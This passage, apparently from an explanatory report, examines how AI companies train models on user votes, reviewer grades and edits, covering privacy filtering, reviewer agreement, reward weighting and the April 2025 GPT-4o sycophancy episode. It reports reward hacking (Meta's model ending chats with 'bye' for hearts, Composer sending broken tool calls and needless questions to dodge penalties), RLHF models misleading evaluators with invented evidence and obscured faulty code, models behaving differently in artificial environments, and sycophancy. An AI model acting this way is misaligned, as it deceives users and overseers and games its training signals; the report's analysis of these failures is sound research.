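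Removing those details does not make a chat anonymous. *Trust No Bot* (2024) found deeply personal disclosures in WildChat, whose users did not have to create an account or give a name. A message about an affair or a diagnosis can be sensitive even if it contains nothing on the filter's list.

Project Lily's reviewers may also see more than the chat. Constantin reports that a summary of the user's "memories" appears above the prompt, and sometimes shows what the person has used ChatGPT for before and where they may live. Some of this may be worth including, because a reviewer who cannot see a stored preference that ChatGPT used in its reply may mark a good answer as strange. But the reviewer would need only the memories that affected the answer.

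Combinations of ordinary facts also identify people. Suppose a summary reveals that someone lives in a town of 20,000 people, has a job that one person in 500 has and has a hobby that one in 40 has. If the job and the hobby are unrelated, the expected number of people in the town who match is 20,000 × 1/500 × 1/40, or one.

Until recently, identifying the person behind a pseudonymous account or conversation took a determined investigator. In *Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs*, Lermen, Swanson and colleagues (2026) gave this task to a language model with internet access. It identified Hacker News users and participants in interviews run by Anthropic with high precision, matching what would take a person hours. The language someone writes in can also identify them. *Can Prompt Anonymity Protect Your Identity From LLM Providers?* (2026) excluded non-English chats from its experiments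 partly because so few people had written them that the language alone made re-identification trivial.

### How much the filter misses

Suppose reviewers read 100,000 chats containing 200,000 identifying details, and the filter catches 98% of them. The other 2% still reach reviewers:

200,000 × (1 − 0.98) = 4,000 details

If no chat contained more than one of these, the filter would have failed in 4% of the chats.

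The 98% is a real figure. In the model card for Privacy Filter, OpenAI (2026) reports a recall of 98.0% on PII-Masking-300k, a set of artificial texts in six European languages. Recall is the share of the private material that the filter finds. On other kinds of text, the public version finds much less:

| Test | Recall | Details reaching reviewers, out of 200,000 |
|---|---|---|
| PII-Masking-300k, tested by OpenAI | 98.0% | 4,000 |
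| English customer-support text, tested by Uppala | 84.1% | 31,800 |
| Medical and legal questions, tested by OpenAI | 79.5% | 41,000 |
| Details with no clue to what they are, tested by OpenAI | 58.4% | 83,200 |
| English financial text, tested by Uppala | 49.0% | 102,000 |

The customer-support and financial figures come from *OpenAI Privacy Filter* (Uppala, 2026), an outside evaluation on 32 datasets. Uppala counted a detail as found only if the filter marked exactly the right characters. OpenAI counted fragments of text in the first and third tests, so the filter got credit for finding part of an address. In some of the cases Uppala counted as misses, the filter may therefore have hidden most of the detail. Nearly all of the private details in these tests are invented, so none of the rows shows how well the filter would work on real chats.

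OpenAI uses a fine-tuned version of the filter in its own work, but its published figures are for the public version. When OpenAI fine-tuned the public model on a tenth of the medical and legal examples, recall on that kind of text rose from 79.5% to 96.0%. OpenAI has not published how well the internal version performs on ChatGPT conversations, which is the figure that matters for Project Lily.

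The filter depends heavily on context. In OpenAI's tests, it found 92% of phone numbers that came straight after a phrase such as "my home landline number", but only 32% of those that appeared alone. For addresses, the rates were 41% and 21%. People often answer a chatbot's question with only the requested detail, and OpenAI warns that the filter is more likely to make mistakes in short texts. It also does worse in long conversations when a detail appears long after the text that explains it.

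A filter set to remove anything remotely suspicious will often remove harmless text, because most chats contain no private information. Hsu and Berlin (2026), in *Broad and Efficient PII Detection with Unified Labels*, calibrated several detectors on 100,000 real WildChat conversations, of which only 0.41% contained a phone number. A detector that wrongly flagged 1% of the others would raise about 1,000 false alarms for 410 real cases. In Uppala's customer-support test, more than half of the passages that Privacy Filter marked did not exactly match anything private. Excessive masking makes review harder, because a reviewer can't judge whether the assistant quoted the right refund date if the filter has hidden it.

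Researchers also disagree about what counts as a private detail. Hsu and Berlin relabelled a newer dataset from the makers of PII-Masking-300k under a rule that a number needs some supporting context to count as private. In five categories, including passport and credit card numbers, between 59% and 86% of the examples counted as private only under the original labels. One of these was a message telling someone to bring an unexplained code, which the dataset labelled a passport number. A filter's measured recall can therefore rise or fall by many points when reviewers change their definition.

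### What the reviewer grades

Reviewers use a grading guide that defines a good answer. For the shop, the guide might require a reply to state the refund date, follow the refund policy and apologise no more than once. The reviewer reads the conversation, scores the reply on each point and writes a sentence or two of criticism.

Tech Times UK's *OpenAI Has Hundreds of Contractors Reading Your ChatGPT Chats Under 'Project Lily'* (2026) describes the guide that OpenAI's contractors follow. They check whether ChatGPT answered the question, and whether it was condescending, flattering, full of emojis or written in obvious "AI-speak". Under the guide, the model can say that it found information, but it cannot talk about what it likes to do "as a chef" or claim to know what a user's experience feels like. The contractors do not grade accuracy, apart from obvious mistakes.

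Other companies ask their reviewers to do more. Anthropic's notice on model training describes reviewers who compare several answers to the same prompt for quality, helpfulness, safety and accuracy. Google's reviewers judge whether Gemini's answers are poor, inaccurate or harmful, and suggest better ones.

These tasks yield different training data. The shop could use single grades with KTO, and choices between two answers with a reward model or DPO. Answers that reviewers write themselves can go into supervised fine-tuning, which teaches the model the reviewers' wording. A written criticism usually needs another step, such as staff revising the guide or having a person or a model rewrite the answer to address the criticism.

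Any address the filter missed will go into the training set with the grade unless the shop checks the text again before exporting it.

### Checking the reviewers

Companies can test reviewers by mixing in conversations that experts have already graded. If a reviewer matches the experts on 45 out of 50, the score is 90%, but with so few examples the margin of error is about eight percentage points either way. A test this size can identify someone who clicks at random, but it is too small to separate a good reviewer from a very good one. The test conversations also tend to have clear answers, since the experts had to agree on them, so a reviewer can get every one right and still be unreliable on difficult conversations.

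For those, the shop can have two people grade the same answer without seeing each other's grades. Suppose they agree on 80% of answers, and each marks 70% as good. Some of that agreement is luck. Two people who handed out "good" at random 70% of the time would both say "good" in 49% of cases and both say "bad" in 9%, so they would agree 58% of the time. Cohen's kappa measures how much of the remaining room for agreement the reviewers actually filled:

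chance agreement = 0.7 × 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.58

kappa = (0.80 − 0.58) / (1 − 0.58) ≈ 0.52

These two are about halfway between chance and perfect agreement. For every 100 answers, their grades look like this:

| | Second reviewer: good | Second reviewer: bad |
|---|---|---|
| First reviewer: good | 60 | 10 |
| First reviewer: bad | 10 | 20 |

The disagreement affects the bad grades most. The second reviewer agrees with 60 of the first reviewer's 70 good grades (86%), but with only 20 of the 30 bad ones (67%). If the shop had one person grade each of its 4,000 conversations, about 1,200 would be marked bad. Training on those grades would teach the model to avoid about 400 answers that a second, equally qualified reviewer would have approved.

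Raw agreement can hide unreliable grading when reviewers mark most answers as good. If two reviewers each marked 90% of answers as good, they would agree on 82% by chance alone. If they agreed on only 80%, kappa would be slightly below zero. They would never have marked the same answer as bad, so their bad grades would be unreliable.

A third reviewer can break ties. If two reviewers disagreed on 20% of conversations, and all disagreements came from independent mistakes, each reviewer would be wrong about 11% of the time (solving 2e(1 − e) = 0.20 for the error rate e). The majority of three would be wrong only about 3.5% of the time, at triple the cost of a single reviewer.

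But reviewers also disagree because the guide is vague or because reasonable people want different things from an answer. A majority vote then treats the more common taste as the correct one. The shop could discard contested answers, but it would lose the hard cases, which are probably the most useful ones to train on. It could also ask a senior reviewer to decide, but that gives one person's judgement a lot of weight. A fourth option is to keep the split and train the reward model to predict it, for example that two reviewers in three would approve.

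One Project Lily reviewer said that the instructions constantly changed and often clashed, according to Tech Times UK. When instructions change, two careful reviewers can give opposite grades because they learned different versions. If a team records which version each grade was based on, it can later separate these cases from real differences of opinion. Otherwise it will train its model on grades that follow both versions.

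### How honest reviewers get it wrong

Carefully reading the shop's 4,000 weekly conversations takes 400 hours at six minutes each. Project Lily reportedly pays more than $50 an hour, and at $50 the shop would pay $20,000 a week. Cutting the time to two minutes per conversation would save more than $13,000, and the change wouldn't be visible in the spreadsheet of grades. Reviewers paid by the conversation also have an incentive to rush. The Lily reviewer described the work as "very rote", and people doing repetitive work tend to look for features they can spot quickly, such as emojis, length or a polite opening, which the model then learns to produce.

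Some reviewers may ask a chatbot to do part of the job. In *Artificial Artificial Artificial Intelligence* (2023), Veselovsky, Ribeiro and West estimated that between 33% and 46% of the crowd workers they had hired to summarise medical abstracts used a language model. The study covered one small group doing one writing task three years ago, so it is weak evidence about today's reviewers, though they face much the same temptation. A company that pays for human reviews may therefore get a chatbot's assessment of its model instead. Agreement checks can make this look like an improvement, because two reviewers who consult the same chatbot will agree more often than two who think for themselves.

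The guide can cause problems even if every reviewer follows it perfectly. Many users like emojis, and some may prefer a chatbot that says it understands how they feel. OpenAI has good reasons to discourage such claims, given its trouble with flattering models, but a rule against emojis is closer to a house style. Agreement is high because every reviewer applies the rule, and preference tuning then amplifies it, so users who would have chosen otherwise never see the alternative.

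Reviewers may also misread users whose lives differ from theirs. A customer in Glasgow who signs off with "that's me sorted" is satisfied, but a reviewer elsewhere might think something still needs sorting. A reviewer who has never waited for a refund to pay the rent may see an angry message as rude and prefer a reply that calms the customer over one that gets the money back sooner. A second reviewer from the same background won't catch the mistake. Agreement among InstructGPT's 40 contractors, for example, could not show whether customers elsewhere would have agreed with them.

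### Wrong answers that convince reviewers

Reviewers can also miss mistakes in an answer. If they reward that answer, training will favour answers that look right, even when they are wrong.

In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (2024), Wen, Zhong and colleagues tested how accurately people judge answers from models before and after RLHF. They gave evaluators three to ten minutes to decide whether an answer was correct, then compared the verdicts with the known solutions. The tasks were questions about long passages (QuALITY) and programming problems (APPS).

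RLHF made the models better at convincing the evaluators, but no better at the tasks. The share of wrong answers that evaluators accepted as correct (the false positive rate) rose by 24.1 percentage points on the reading questions in QuALITY and 18.3 on the programming problems in APPS. On the reading questions, the trained models learned to invent or select evidence and to argue more consistently for wrong answers. On the programming problems, they wrote faulty code that was harder to read and that passed the simple tests people were likely to try.

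The training rewarded the models for winning approval, and persuasive wrong answers won it, even though nobody had asked the models to deceive anyone. The models were small by today's standards and the evaluators worked under a time limit, so the percentages should not be applied to current systems. But a limit of several minutes is fairly realistic for paid review, and people have more trouble checking answers as the subject gets harder.

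Later work has mostly tested deliberate persuasion, a different problem. In *Large Language Models Are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Human Persuaders* (2025), Schoenegger and colleagues had people take a quiz while a chat partner tried to steer them towards right or wrong answers. When the aim was to mislead, Claude 3.5 Sonnet lowered their scores more than human persuaders who were paid to succeed did. This shows that a fluent model can talk people out of correct answers, but not how often ordinary preference tuning produces such a model.

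The usual quality checks are poor at catching persuasive errors. If both reviewers miss an error, they agree and kappa goes up. A test case with a known answer helps only if it contains the kind of mistake that training has made harder to spot in the new model's answers. Project Lily's reviewers, who flag only obvious errors, would have little chance of noticing such mistakes, so OpenAI has to measure accuracy another way. For code, a company can run a thorough set of tests. The shop can check the promised refund date against its payment system before a reviewer sees the reply, and leave the reviewer to judge the tone.

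### Leaks at the companies that supply reviewers

AI companies often hire reviewers through specialist firms, which then hold grading guides, data samples and the workers' personal records. An attacker who cannot break into the AI company may find it easier to break into one of these firms.

Companies can expose confidential documents without being attacked. In June 2025, Business Insider found that Scale AI, a large supplier of training data, had kept thousands of pages of project documents in Google Docs that anyone with the link could open. The documents covered work for Meta, Google and xAI. Some contained instructions marked confidential, and others listed contractors' names and private email addresses, sometimes with notes on suspected cheating. Outsiders could also edit some of the files. Scale AI said it would investigate, and it disabled public sharing. Business Insider did not describe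 any exposed user chat logs, and no theft of the documents is known. A leaked guide is still useful to an attacker because it explains which answers earn high grades.

In spring 2026, hackers broke into Mercor, which recruits specialists such as doctors and lawyers to write and grade training data for AI companies. Mercor confirmed that it was among the companies affected when attackers tampered with LiteLLM, a free software component that connects programs to AI models. Hackers claimed to have taken several terabytes of data, including source code and contractors' records. Meta paused its work with Mercor. OpenAI investigated whether its training material had been exposed, but said the incident did not affect its users' data.

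## How feedback is turned into a new model

The online shop now has votes, follow-up messages and reviewers' grades. To train on them, it has to turn them into numbers and decide what to do when they conflict.

### From reactions to one score

The records that the shop filters out also affect the next model, because training can't correct a kind of answer that never appears in the data.

The shop then needs scores for the records it keeps. A method such as KTO can use single votes directly, but many companies train a reward model on the votes so that they can also score answers nobody voted on. A company with several aims may train several reward models, and the simplest way to combine them is a weighted sum:

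total = 0.7 × helpfulness + 0.3 × safety + w × user reaction

Suppose answer A tells the customer when the refund will arrive and why it is late, while answer B apologizes warmly but gives no date. Customers tend to react well to answer B.

| | Helpfulness | Safety | User reaction | Total, w = 0.1 | Total, w = 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer A | 1.5 | 1.0 | 0.2 | 1.37 | 1.41 |
| Answer B | 0.9 | 1.0 | 2.0 | 1.13 | 1.53 |

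Training favours the answer with the date at w = 0.1 and the apology at w = 0.3. The order flips at about 0.23, and the shop can't tell from the data which side of that value to choose. The effect of the weight also depends on the scale of the scores. If the reaction scores were spread twice as widely, a weight of 0.1 would have the effect of 0.2.

The shop could instead count the user reaction only for answers that score at least 1.2 on helpfulness. Answer B would then total 0.93, and A would win at any weight. This minimum protects helpfulness better than a sum does, provided the helpfulness score is accurate.

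### Meta's training on hearts

The most detailed public account of training a consumer chatbot on users' reactions is Meta's *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (Han, Chen and colleagues, 2025). It describes training models on the heart-shaped "Love" reactions that Meta AI users can add to an answer. Only about one message in 1,000 gets a heart.

They chose hearts over thumbs-up votes partly because hearts were more closely linked to whether people kept using the chatbot. When the share of a new user's first-day messages with a heart was ten percentage points higher, the odds that the user was still active in the second week were 8% higher, compared with 5% for thumbs-up votes. This is only a correlation, since people who enjoy a chatbot are more likely both to give hearts and to come back.

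The team trained a reward model on a million answers, each with up to ten turns of the preceding conversation, to predict whether an answer would receive a heart. They picked the examples so that 10% had one, a hundred times the actual rate, but this shouldn't much affect which of two answers scores higher. In pairs where only one answer had a heart, the model scored that answer higher 85% of the time.

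Some of that accuracy may come from recognising the kind of conversation rather than the quality of the answer. Users often gave hearts to encouraging messages and friendly farewells. The reward model was poor at distinguishing true answers from false ones, and it sometimes gave low scores to justified refusals because people rarely give refusals a heart. Filtering out such examples barely helped, so the team kept them and relied on a separate safety reward to compensate.

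They then trained three versions of a Llama 3 model with 70 billion parameters. For each prompt, the model wrote four answers and was trained towards the one with the highest score. In every version, the score gave helpfulness a weight of 0.7 and safety 0.3, while the weight for hearts was 0, 0.1 or 0.3. Each version answered at least a million prompts from randomly assigned users.

| | No heart reward | Weight 0.1 | Weight 0.3 |
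|---|---|---|---|
| Hearts per million answers, approximately | 1,000 | 1,097 | 1,280 |
| Average helpfulness score | 1.53 | 1.46 | 1.28 |
| Unsafe answers to deliberately difficult prompts | 11.4% | 12.8% | 12.7% |
| Answers containing "bye" | 0.72% | 2.0% | 2.8% |

Hearts rose by 9.7% in the middle version and 28% in the last. The 9.7% increase is uncertain, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly 1% to 19%. The true interval is probably wider, because the calculation treats every prompt as independent even though one person can send many.

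Han and colleagues describe the loss of helpfulness as 4% and 16%, but percentages are a poor measure here because a reward model of this type has no natural zero. The preference formula from the first section gives a better measure. By that formula, a gap of 0.25 points, if it were the same for every prompt, would mean that about 56 people in 100 preferred the answer from the version without the heart reward, which is a noticeable but modest loss.

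The heart reward mostly changed the model's tone, which became more cheerful, with more exclamation marks. It also led to reward hacking. In the training data, messages containing "bye" were twice as likely as the average message to receive a heart, and the version with the highest weight, 0.3, started ending conversations for no reason. When one user typed gibberish several times in a row, it said goodbye each time. Han and colleagues saw this repetition only at 0.3, but at 0.1 "bye" was already almost three times as common as in the baseline. Both versions asked about half as many follow-up questions as the baseline.

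A test based on hearts would not have caught this. Across ten earlier versions of the chatbot, the reward model's average score had a 0.95 correlation with the change in hearts. It also predicted hearts reasonably well for the new versions, whose scores rose by 18% and 33% while hearts rose by 9.7% and 28%. The reward model correctly predicted what users would react to, and the version that kept saying goodbye still got the most hearts. Optimizing for user reactions can also make a model flatter people, as OpenAI found with GPT-4o.

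Trying several weights and choosing a moderate one limited the problem. Han and colleagues also suggest counting the heart score only when the helpfulness score is high, like the shop's minimum, but they did not test this. Such a minimum might help because each reward model in their experiment scored only answers to its own set of prompts, so the helpfulness reward model did not score goodbyes in reply to prompts from the heart set.

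### Periodic and continuous retraining

Meta's experiment followed the usual periodic pattern of collecting a large batch of feedback before retraining. Cursor, which makes an AI code editor, retrains its coding model Composer continuously. *Improving Composer through real-time RL* (Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, March 2026) reported that the company could release a new version as often as every five hours.

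In each cycle, software in the editor records how programmers respond to the current version of the model. Cursor turns billions of tokens of this data into rewards, uses them to adjust the model's weights, and then runs tests, including its own benchmark, CursorBench. If performance has not dropped significantly, Cursor releases the new version to people who use Auto, the setting that lets Cursor choose the model.

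The short cycle keeps the data on-policy, or nearly so. To see why that helps, suppose the shop's assistant used to begin 20% of its replies with a long apology, and retraining has cut this to 2%. The old logs contain ten times too many apologies, but the shop can correct for that by giving those replies a tenth of the weight. If the new version has also begun to promise refund dates without checking them, and the old version never did, the old logs contain no examples to reweight.

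Jackson and colleagues say that user signals are so noisy that training on them takes large batches even when the data is fresh. Old data would make this harder and increase the risk that training reinforces a habit past the point where it helps.

In a live comparison with users, continuous training improved Composer 1.5 modestly. The rate at which its edits stayed in the code rose by 2.28%, and dissatisfied follow-up messages fell by 3.13%. The delay before a response also fell by 10.3%, which may explain some of the drop in dissatisfaction. Cursor did not publish the underlying rates, the number of users or a margin of error, so it is hard to tell how reliable these gains are.

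Releasing new versions more often leaves less time to test each one. A live trial of a coding model often takes a week, and a company that released a version every five hours would release 33 in that time. It could not wait to see whether accepted code caused a fault several days later, or whether users came back the following week. Small losses can also add up unnoticed. If the tests only detect a drop of 1% or more, ten successive versions that are each 0.5% worse than the one before will all pass, although the last is about 5% worse than the original. Comparing each candidate with a fixed older version, as well as with its predecessor, would reveal this.

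Continuous retraining also gives users less time to change their minds about sharing data. Composer usually receives feedback within an hour of suggesting an edit, so if a programmer shares a session and regrets it the next morning, the session may already have influenced the weights. But a company with a short cycle can correct a newly discovered fault the same day, while one that retrains every few months may have to leave the fault in place or find a workaround.

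### Two loopholes in Composer's rewards

Composer calls tools to do things like open a file or run a command. Cursor originally left examples with invalid tool calls out of the training data. Composer then began to send broken calls on tasks it was likely to fail, and so avoided the penalty for failing.

Training never rewarded broken calls, but they probably became more common because the probabilities of everything a model might do must add up to one. On hard tasks, training made failed attempts less likely, so the alternatives became more likely, and no example made broken calls less likely. Cursor fixed the problem by keeping the broken calls in the data and counting them as failures.

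The other loophole involved questions. Part of Composer's reward depended on the edits it made, and code it did not write could not earn a penalty. Suppose an edit scores +1 if the programmer keeps it and −1 otherwise, while a question scores 0. If the chance of the programmer keeping the edit is p, the average score for editing is

p × 1 + (1 − p) × (−1) = 2p − 1

This is negative when p is less than 0.5, so the model does better by asking a question, which is reasonable if the request is ambiguous. But the model gains just as much by asking a needless question about a clear but difficult request. Composer learned to put off risky edits by asking questions, and Jackson and colleagues say the share of responses with edits would have fallen steeply if they had done nothing.

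They noticed the decline through monitoring and changed the reward until the rate of editing stabilised. They have not published the new formula. One option would be to deduct 0.2 points for each question, so that asking gives a higher expected reward than editing only when p is below 0.4. The deduction would have to be small, because it would also discourage questions that save the programmer from a bad edit.

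Jackson and colleagues argue that training on real users makes reward hacking a bigger risk but also harder to get away with. In a simulation, a model that cheats gets a higher score. Programmers with work to finish are less likely to accept the result, so each attempt to cheat alerts developers to a problem they can fix.

Real sessions avoid a weakness of simulations. In Sequoia Capital's *How Cursor Trained Composer on Fireworks*, Cursor researcher Federico Cassano said that a model can sometimes detect that it is in an artificial environment and may behave differently there than in production. Users also have a fairly good chance of noticing mistakes in code, because a faulty program often fails when they run it.

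But the argument holds only if the reward captures what users want, and both loopholes arose because it didn't. While Cursor was discarding the examples with broken calls, any annoyance those calls caused programmers could not affect training. Cursor caught the unnecessary questions by tracking how often Composer edited any code.

Cursor's published measures could even have improved because of the second loophole. Suppose Composer attempts 80 easy edits and 20 hard ones, and programmers keep 90% of the easy edits and half of the hard ones, or 82 out of 100. If Composer then asks a question instead of attempting ten of the hard edits, programmers keep 77 out of 90, or 86%. The share of edits they keep has gone up, but they have less usable code. Cursor's results don't include how often each version in the live comparison attempted an edit, so they can't rule out some effect of this kind.

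Meta's hearts are another counterexample, because real users gave them to responses that used the trick. Users help expose reward hacking when it bothers them quickly and the company records their reaction. A chatbot user who gets a pleasant but wrong answer may never complain.

Cursor still trains its models on synthetic tasks. It used 25 times as many for Composer 2.5, released in May 2026, as for Composer 2, and made some of them by deleting features from real codebases. It also attached written feedback to the step where the model went wrong and adjusted the model's output for that step only. A single score for a long session can't show which step caused the failure.

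### How programmers' edits train code assistants

GitHub, which Microsoft owns, announced in *Updates to our Privacy Statement and Terms of Service* (2026) that from 24 April it would train AI models on what people type into its assistant Copilot and what they receive, including code snippets and their context. The change applies to people on the Free, Pro and Pro+ plans unless they opt out, while Business and Enterprise customers are exempt. According to The Decoder's *GitHub will use Copilot interaction data to train AI models*, the data includes file names and repository structure, and GitHub may share it with Microsoft but not with outside model providers. GitHub said that training on data from Microsoft employees had already raised the share of suggestions that people accepted.

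In November, Gong, Liggett and colleagues (2026) explained in *Building a Unified Inline Code Editing Model for GitHub Copilot* how Microsoft had trained a new model for the suggestions that appear while a programmer types. They used recordings of editing sessions but did not say whose, so it is unclear whether any came from the April change.

Software replays a recording up to a certain point, and the model has to predict the programmer's next edit. The correct answer is what the programmer actually did. In 45% of the 17,454 examples in the first training set, the correct answer was to suggest nothing, because unwanted suggestions interrupt people.

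In the reinforcement learning that followed, a language model graded each suggestion as a pass or a fail. Microsoft used programmers' past acceptances and dismissals to improve this grader rather than directly as rewards. An AI agent compared the grader's verdicts with the programmers' reactions, looked for patterns in the mistakes and rewrote the grading instructions. An accidental keypress probably has less influence this way than as a training label. After 24 rounds, the grader wrongly failed 8.4% fewer suggestions and wrongly passed 1.1% fewer. But the team measured these gains on the same examples it had used to improve the grader, which may do less well on new ones.

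Microsoft used separate graders to check for known faults, such as code inserted in the wrong place, and a suggestion that failed any of these checks scored zero however good it was otherwise. An earlier design also gave a bonus to responses with several edits, which Microsoft later removed. Some models trained with the bonus had padded their responses with trivial comments. In a rough comparison, an AI judge estimated a typical acceptance rate of 30.7% for nine models trained with the bonus and 34.4% for nine trained without it.

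The team tested versions of the model on 19 known problem cases, then on larger test sets, then with its own staff, and finally with a small share of users. In one round, two candidates met all the numerical criteria, but staff found that the models made suggestions too often, misplaced code and duplicated lines.

The live trials also showed how much users' reactions depend on the software around a model. With the existing interface, users dismissed 12% more of the new model's suggestions than of the old system's. After four changes to the interface, they dismissed 10% fewer, although neither difference is statistically significant after correcting for the number of measures tested. A separate trial kept the model the same and only stopped ignored suggestions from reappearing in another form, and dismissals fell by 22%. A company that trained directly on dismissals could therefore adjust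 the model's weights to compensate for a fault in the interface.

Another approach is to train on the user's corrected version of the model's output. Dong, Liang and colleagues (2026) did this in *Echo*, with a code-completion system that developers use at the Chinese technology company Tencent. If the system suggests a line that multiplies price by quantity and the developer adds the tax, the next version is trained to produce the corrected line. A correction provides more information than a rejection, which shows only that something was wrong.

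To find the corrected code, the software saves the text just before and after the cursor when the model makes its suggestion. Once the developer moves to another file or changes that surrounding text, the software takes whatever is now between the two saved pieces. This is often much longer than one suggestion, so a language model cuts it down to the next small unit, and another check removes doubtful examples.

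The share of suggestions that developers accepted rose from 25.7% to 35.7%, a large gain for a system in daily use, and Dong and colleagues found that performance kept improving as they added data. But they had shortened the training examples so that a developer could check each one within seconds, and short suggestions may be easier to accept without saving more work. The code a developer leaves behind can also be unfinished or wrong, and training directly on users' text carries the memorisation risk that Pappu and colleagues measured.

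### Learning from what users write

Chatbot users rarely write a corrected answer, but they often say what was wrong with the original. Researchers are trying to use these messages, so far mostly in laboratory experiments on existing chat logs or simulated tasks.

Jin, Xu and colleagues at Meta used the WildChat conversations in *The Era of Real-World Human Interaction* (2025). An AI classifier labelled 26.5% of users' messages as requests for another attempt that included some feedback, and only 1.25% as praise. The researchers had a model rewrite each unsatisfactory answer using the user's complaint. They then paired the rewrite with the original for DPO, with the rewrite as the preferred answer, and discarded the pair if a reward model scored the rewrite below the original.

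The team also used a model to summarise each user's preferences from past conversations, and trained the chatbot to take the summary into account. For each request without feedback, the chatbot wrote 64 answers, and a reward model given the summary picked the best and the worst. On AlpacaEval 2.0, a common test of how well models follow instructions, this second method had a win rate of 77.9%, higher than all the alternatives the team tried, including training on users' complaints about particular answers.

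Training on conversations in which a user pointed out a faulty step in a solution raised average accuracy on four reasoning tests from 26.5% to 31.8%. But the researchers simulated those users from a dataset in which people had already marked the errors, so every complaint was specific and probably correct. In the WildChat experiments, they replaced ChatGPT's answers with ones from the smaller model they were training, so some complaints may not have matched the new answers. Jin and colleagues found that careful filtering was essential, which fits the mixed results Liu and colleagues got when they used the same kind of data less selectively.

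The summaries also show how much the choice of signal matters. In a sample of 5,000 WildChat users, 84.5% seemed to prefer a serious, formal tone and only 4.9% a casual or humorous one. Training on hearts moved Meta's chatbot in the opposite direction. These results don't directly contradict each other, because the two groups of users differ and a language model inferred the WildChat preferences. But a company that trained only on hearts would learn mainly from the moments when users feel like sending one.

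A single follow-up message can contain several kinds of feedback as well as new requests. A customer might tell a shop's assistant, "The refund was due on the 12th, not the 21st. Could you put the dates in a table? And cancel my other order." The assistant should always get the date right, but it should not start putting every customer's dates in a table. The cancellation is a new request and isn't feedback on the previous answer.

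In *Different Feedback, Different Updates*, Li, Pan and colleagues (2026) used a model to split messages into necessary corrections, optional refinements and everything else. The corrections changed the default behaviour of the model being trained. The refinements trained a second component, which reads each answer and decides whether to ask for a revision. The rest had no influence. Because the system learned from old logs, which are off-policy, they added a penalty to keep behaviour unrelated to the corrections close to the original. The system performed well on two research benchmarks, at least one of which uses simulated feedback. However, if one person's preference is misclassified as a necessary correction, it could still change the default behaviour for all users.

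In *Online Experiential Learning for Language Models* (Dong, Ye and colleagues, 2026), a team at Microsoft Research repeated the whole cycle of use and retraining. They let models play two simple puzzle games without telling them the rules. After a set of games, each model wrote down general lessons from the transcripts. The researchers then trained it to play as though the lessons were in its prompt, and had it play more games. The models improved from round to round, and by the third round one model's responses in one of the games were about 30% shorter. The written lessons worked much better than the raw transcripts, and worked best when they came from the same model that was being trained. Training a model on its own answers also did less damage to its other abilities than training it on answers it had not produced.

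This approach could appeal to a company because it needs no reward model and no copy of the user's environment. But the games always gave clear and truthful feedback, such as that a move had hit a wall, whereas customers can be mistaken, change their minds or lie.

### What the chatbot companies disclose

OpenAI, Anthropic and Google tell users more about whose conversations they may train on than about how the training works. OpenAI's account of the GPT-4o incident, for instance, did not give the weight of users' votes in the reward. The companies' help pages and privacy notices do not state whether a particular vote helps train a reward model, leads someone to revise the grading guide, or only counts towards a satisfaction figure. They also do not state how much of the training data comes from users or how much the feedback improves the models.

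Even companies that publish more leave out details. Han and colleagues give the weights for Meta's experiment but don't say whether Meta adopted any of the three versions. Cursor describes two failures but doesn't give its reward formula, and Microsoft explains its grader in detail but doesn't identify the people behind the recordings.

Some secrecy is reasonable, since a full description of the scoring would help competitors and anyone trying to manipulate the model. Outsiders would also learn little from the weights alone, because their effect depends on the scale of the scores. It would be more useful to publish a comparison like Meta's, between two versions that differ only in the weight of users' reactions, and report the changes in helpfulness, safety and tone. Users could then see how their votes affect the model without seeing the exact formula.

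## How honest feedback makes a model flattering or biased

Even when users vote sincerely and reviewers follow their guide, the next model may flatter people or serve some groups worse than others, because votes and grades measure answer quality imperfectly. Sycophancy means agreeing with or flattering users at the expense of accuracy or their interests. The best-known case occurred in ChatGPT in April 2025.

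### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

On 24 April 2025, OpenAI began releasing an update to GPT-4o, and by the next day it had reached all of ChatGPT. The update combined several changes that had looked beneficial individually, including fresher data, changes to memory and a new reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down votes.

The new version was noticeably more sycophantic. Besides flattering people, it validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. OpenAI acknowledged that this could be a safety problem for people who were emotionally dependent on the chatbot or in poor mental health.

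OpenAI's GPT-4o update generally did well in automatic tests before launch, and the small group of users who tried it seemed to like it. Staff had discussed the risk of sycophancy in GPT-4o for some time, and OpenAI's Model Spec discourages it, but no launch test measured it and the company had not asked its hands-on testers to look for it. Some of those testers still said the model felt slightly off. OpenAI gave more weight to the favourable results and released the update, which it later called the wrong decision.

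Staff watched usage and feedback over the weekend, and by Sunday they could see that something was wrong. They changed the system prompt that night and began restoring the previous version on Monday.

In its first statement, OpenAI said it had focused too much on short-term feedback. Its longer account of 2 May is more cautious, offering an "early assessment" that the changes may have made the model more sycophantic. OpenAI believes that together they weakened its primary reward signal, which had been holding sycophancy in check, and that users' votes probably amplified the shift. Memory made the problem worse in some cases, but OpenAI had no evidence that it did so broadly. Neither statement compares the update with a version trained without the votes, so outsiders can't tell how much of the flattery the votes caused.

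OpenAI promised to treat problems with a model's behaviour, such as deception or an unsuitable personality, as grounds for blocking a launch, even if the evidence was a tester's impression and the metrics looked good. It also promised to test for sycophancy, offer interested users an early trial, and announce even subtle updates along with their known limitations. It planned to give long-term satisfaction more weight when using feedback, but did not say it would stop training on votes.

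### How two harmless changes add up to flattery

Suppose someone shows a chatbot a business plan that will lose money. A candid answer points this out and scores 0.8 on quality and 0.5 on predicted votes. A flattering answer praises the plan and scores 0.6 and 0.8. If the total reward is quality plus w times votes, flattery wins when

0.6 + 0.8w > 0.8 + 0.5w, which means w > 0.2 / 0.3 ≈ 0.67

The main reward can also lose weight, as OpenAI believes happened with GPT-4o. The table shows the total scores for four combinations of weights:

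| Weight on quality | Weight on votes | Candid answer | Flattering answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0.80 | 0.60 |
| 1 | 0.5 | 1.05 | 1.00 |
| 0.7 | 0 | 0.56 | 0.42 |
| 0.7 | 0.5 | 0.81 | 0.82 |

The candid answer stays ahead if the company only adds the votes or only reduces the weight on quality. If the company makes both changes, the flattering answer wins, so a team that tested each change separately would have missed the problem.

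The threshold of 0.67 is specific to this pair of answers. In general, the threshold is the candid answer's lead in quality divided by the flattering answer's lead in votes. For a maths question, a correct answer might lead by 0.5 on quality and trail by only 0.1 on votes, so the flattering answer would score higher only if w, the weight on votes, were above 5. As a company raises w, flattery should appear first in personal advice and matters of taste, where quality scores are closer together. Scores on maths and coding tests could stay the same while this happened.

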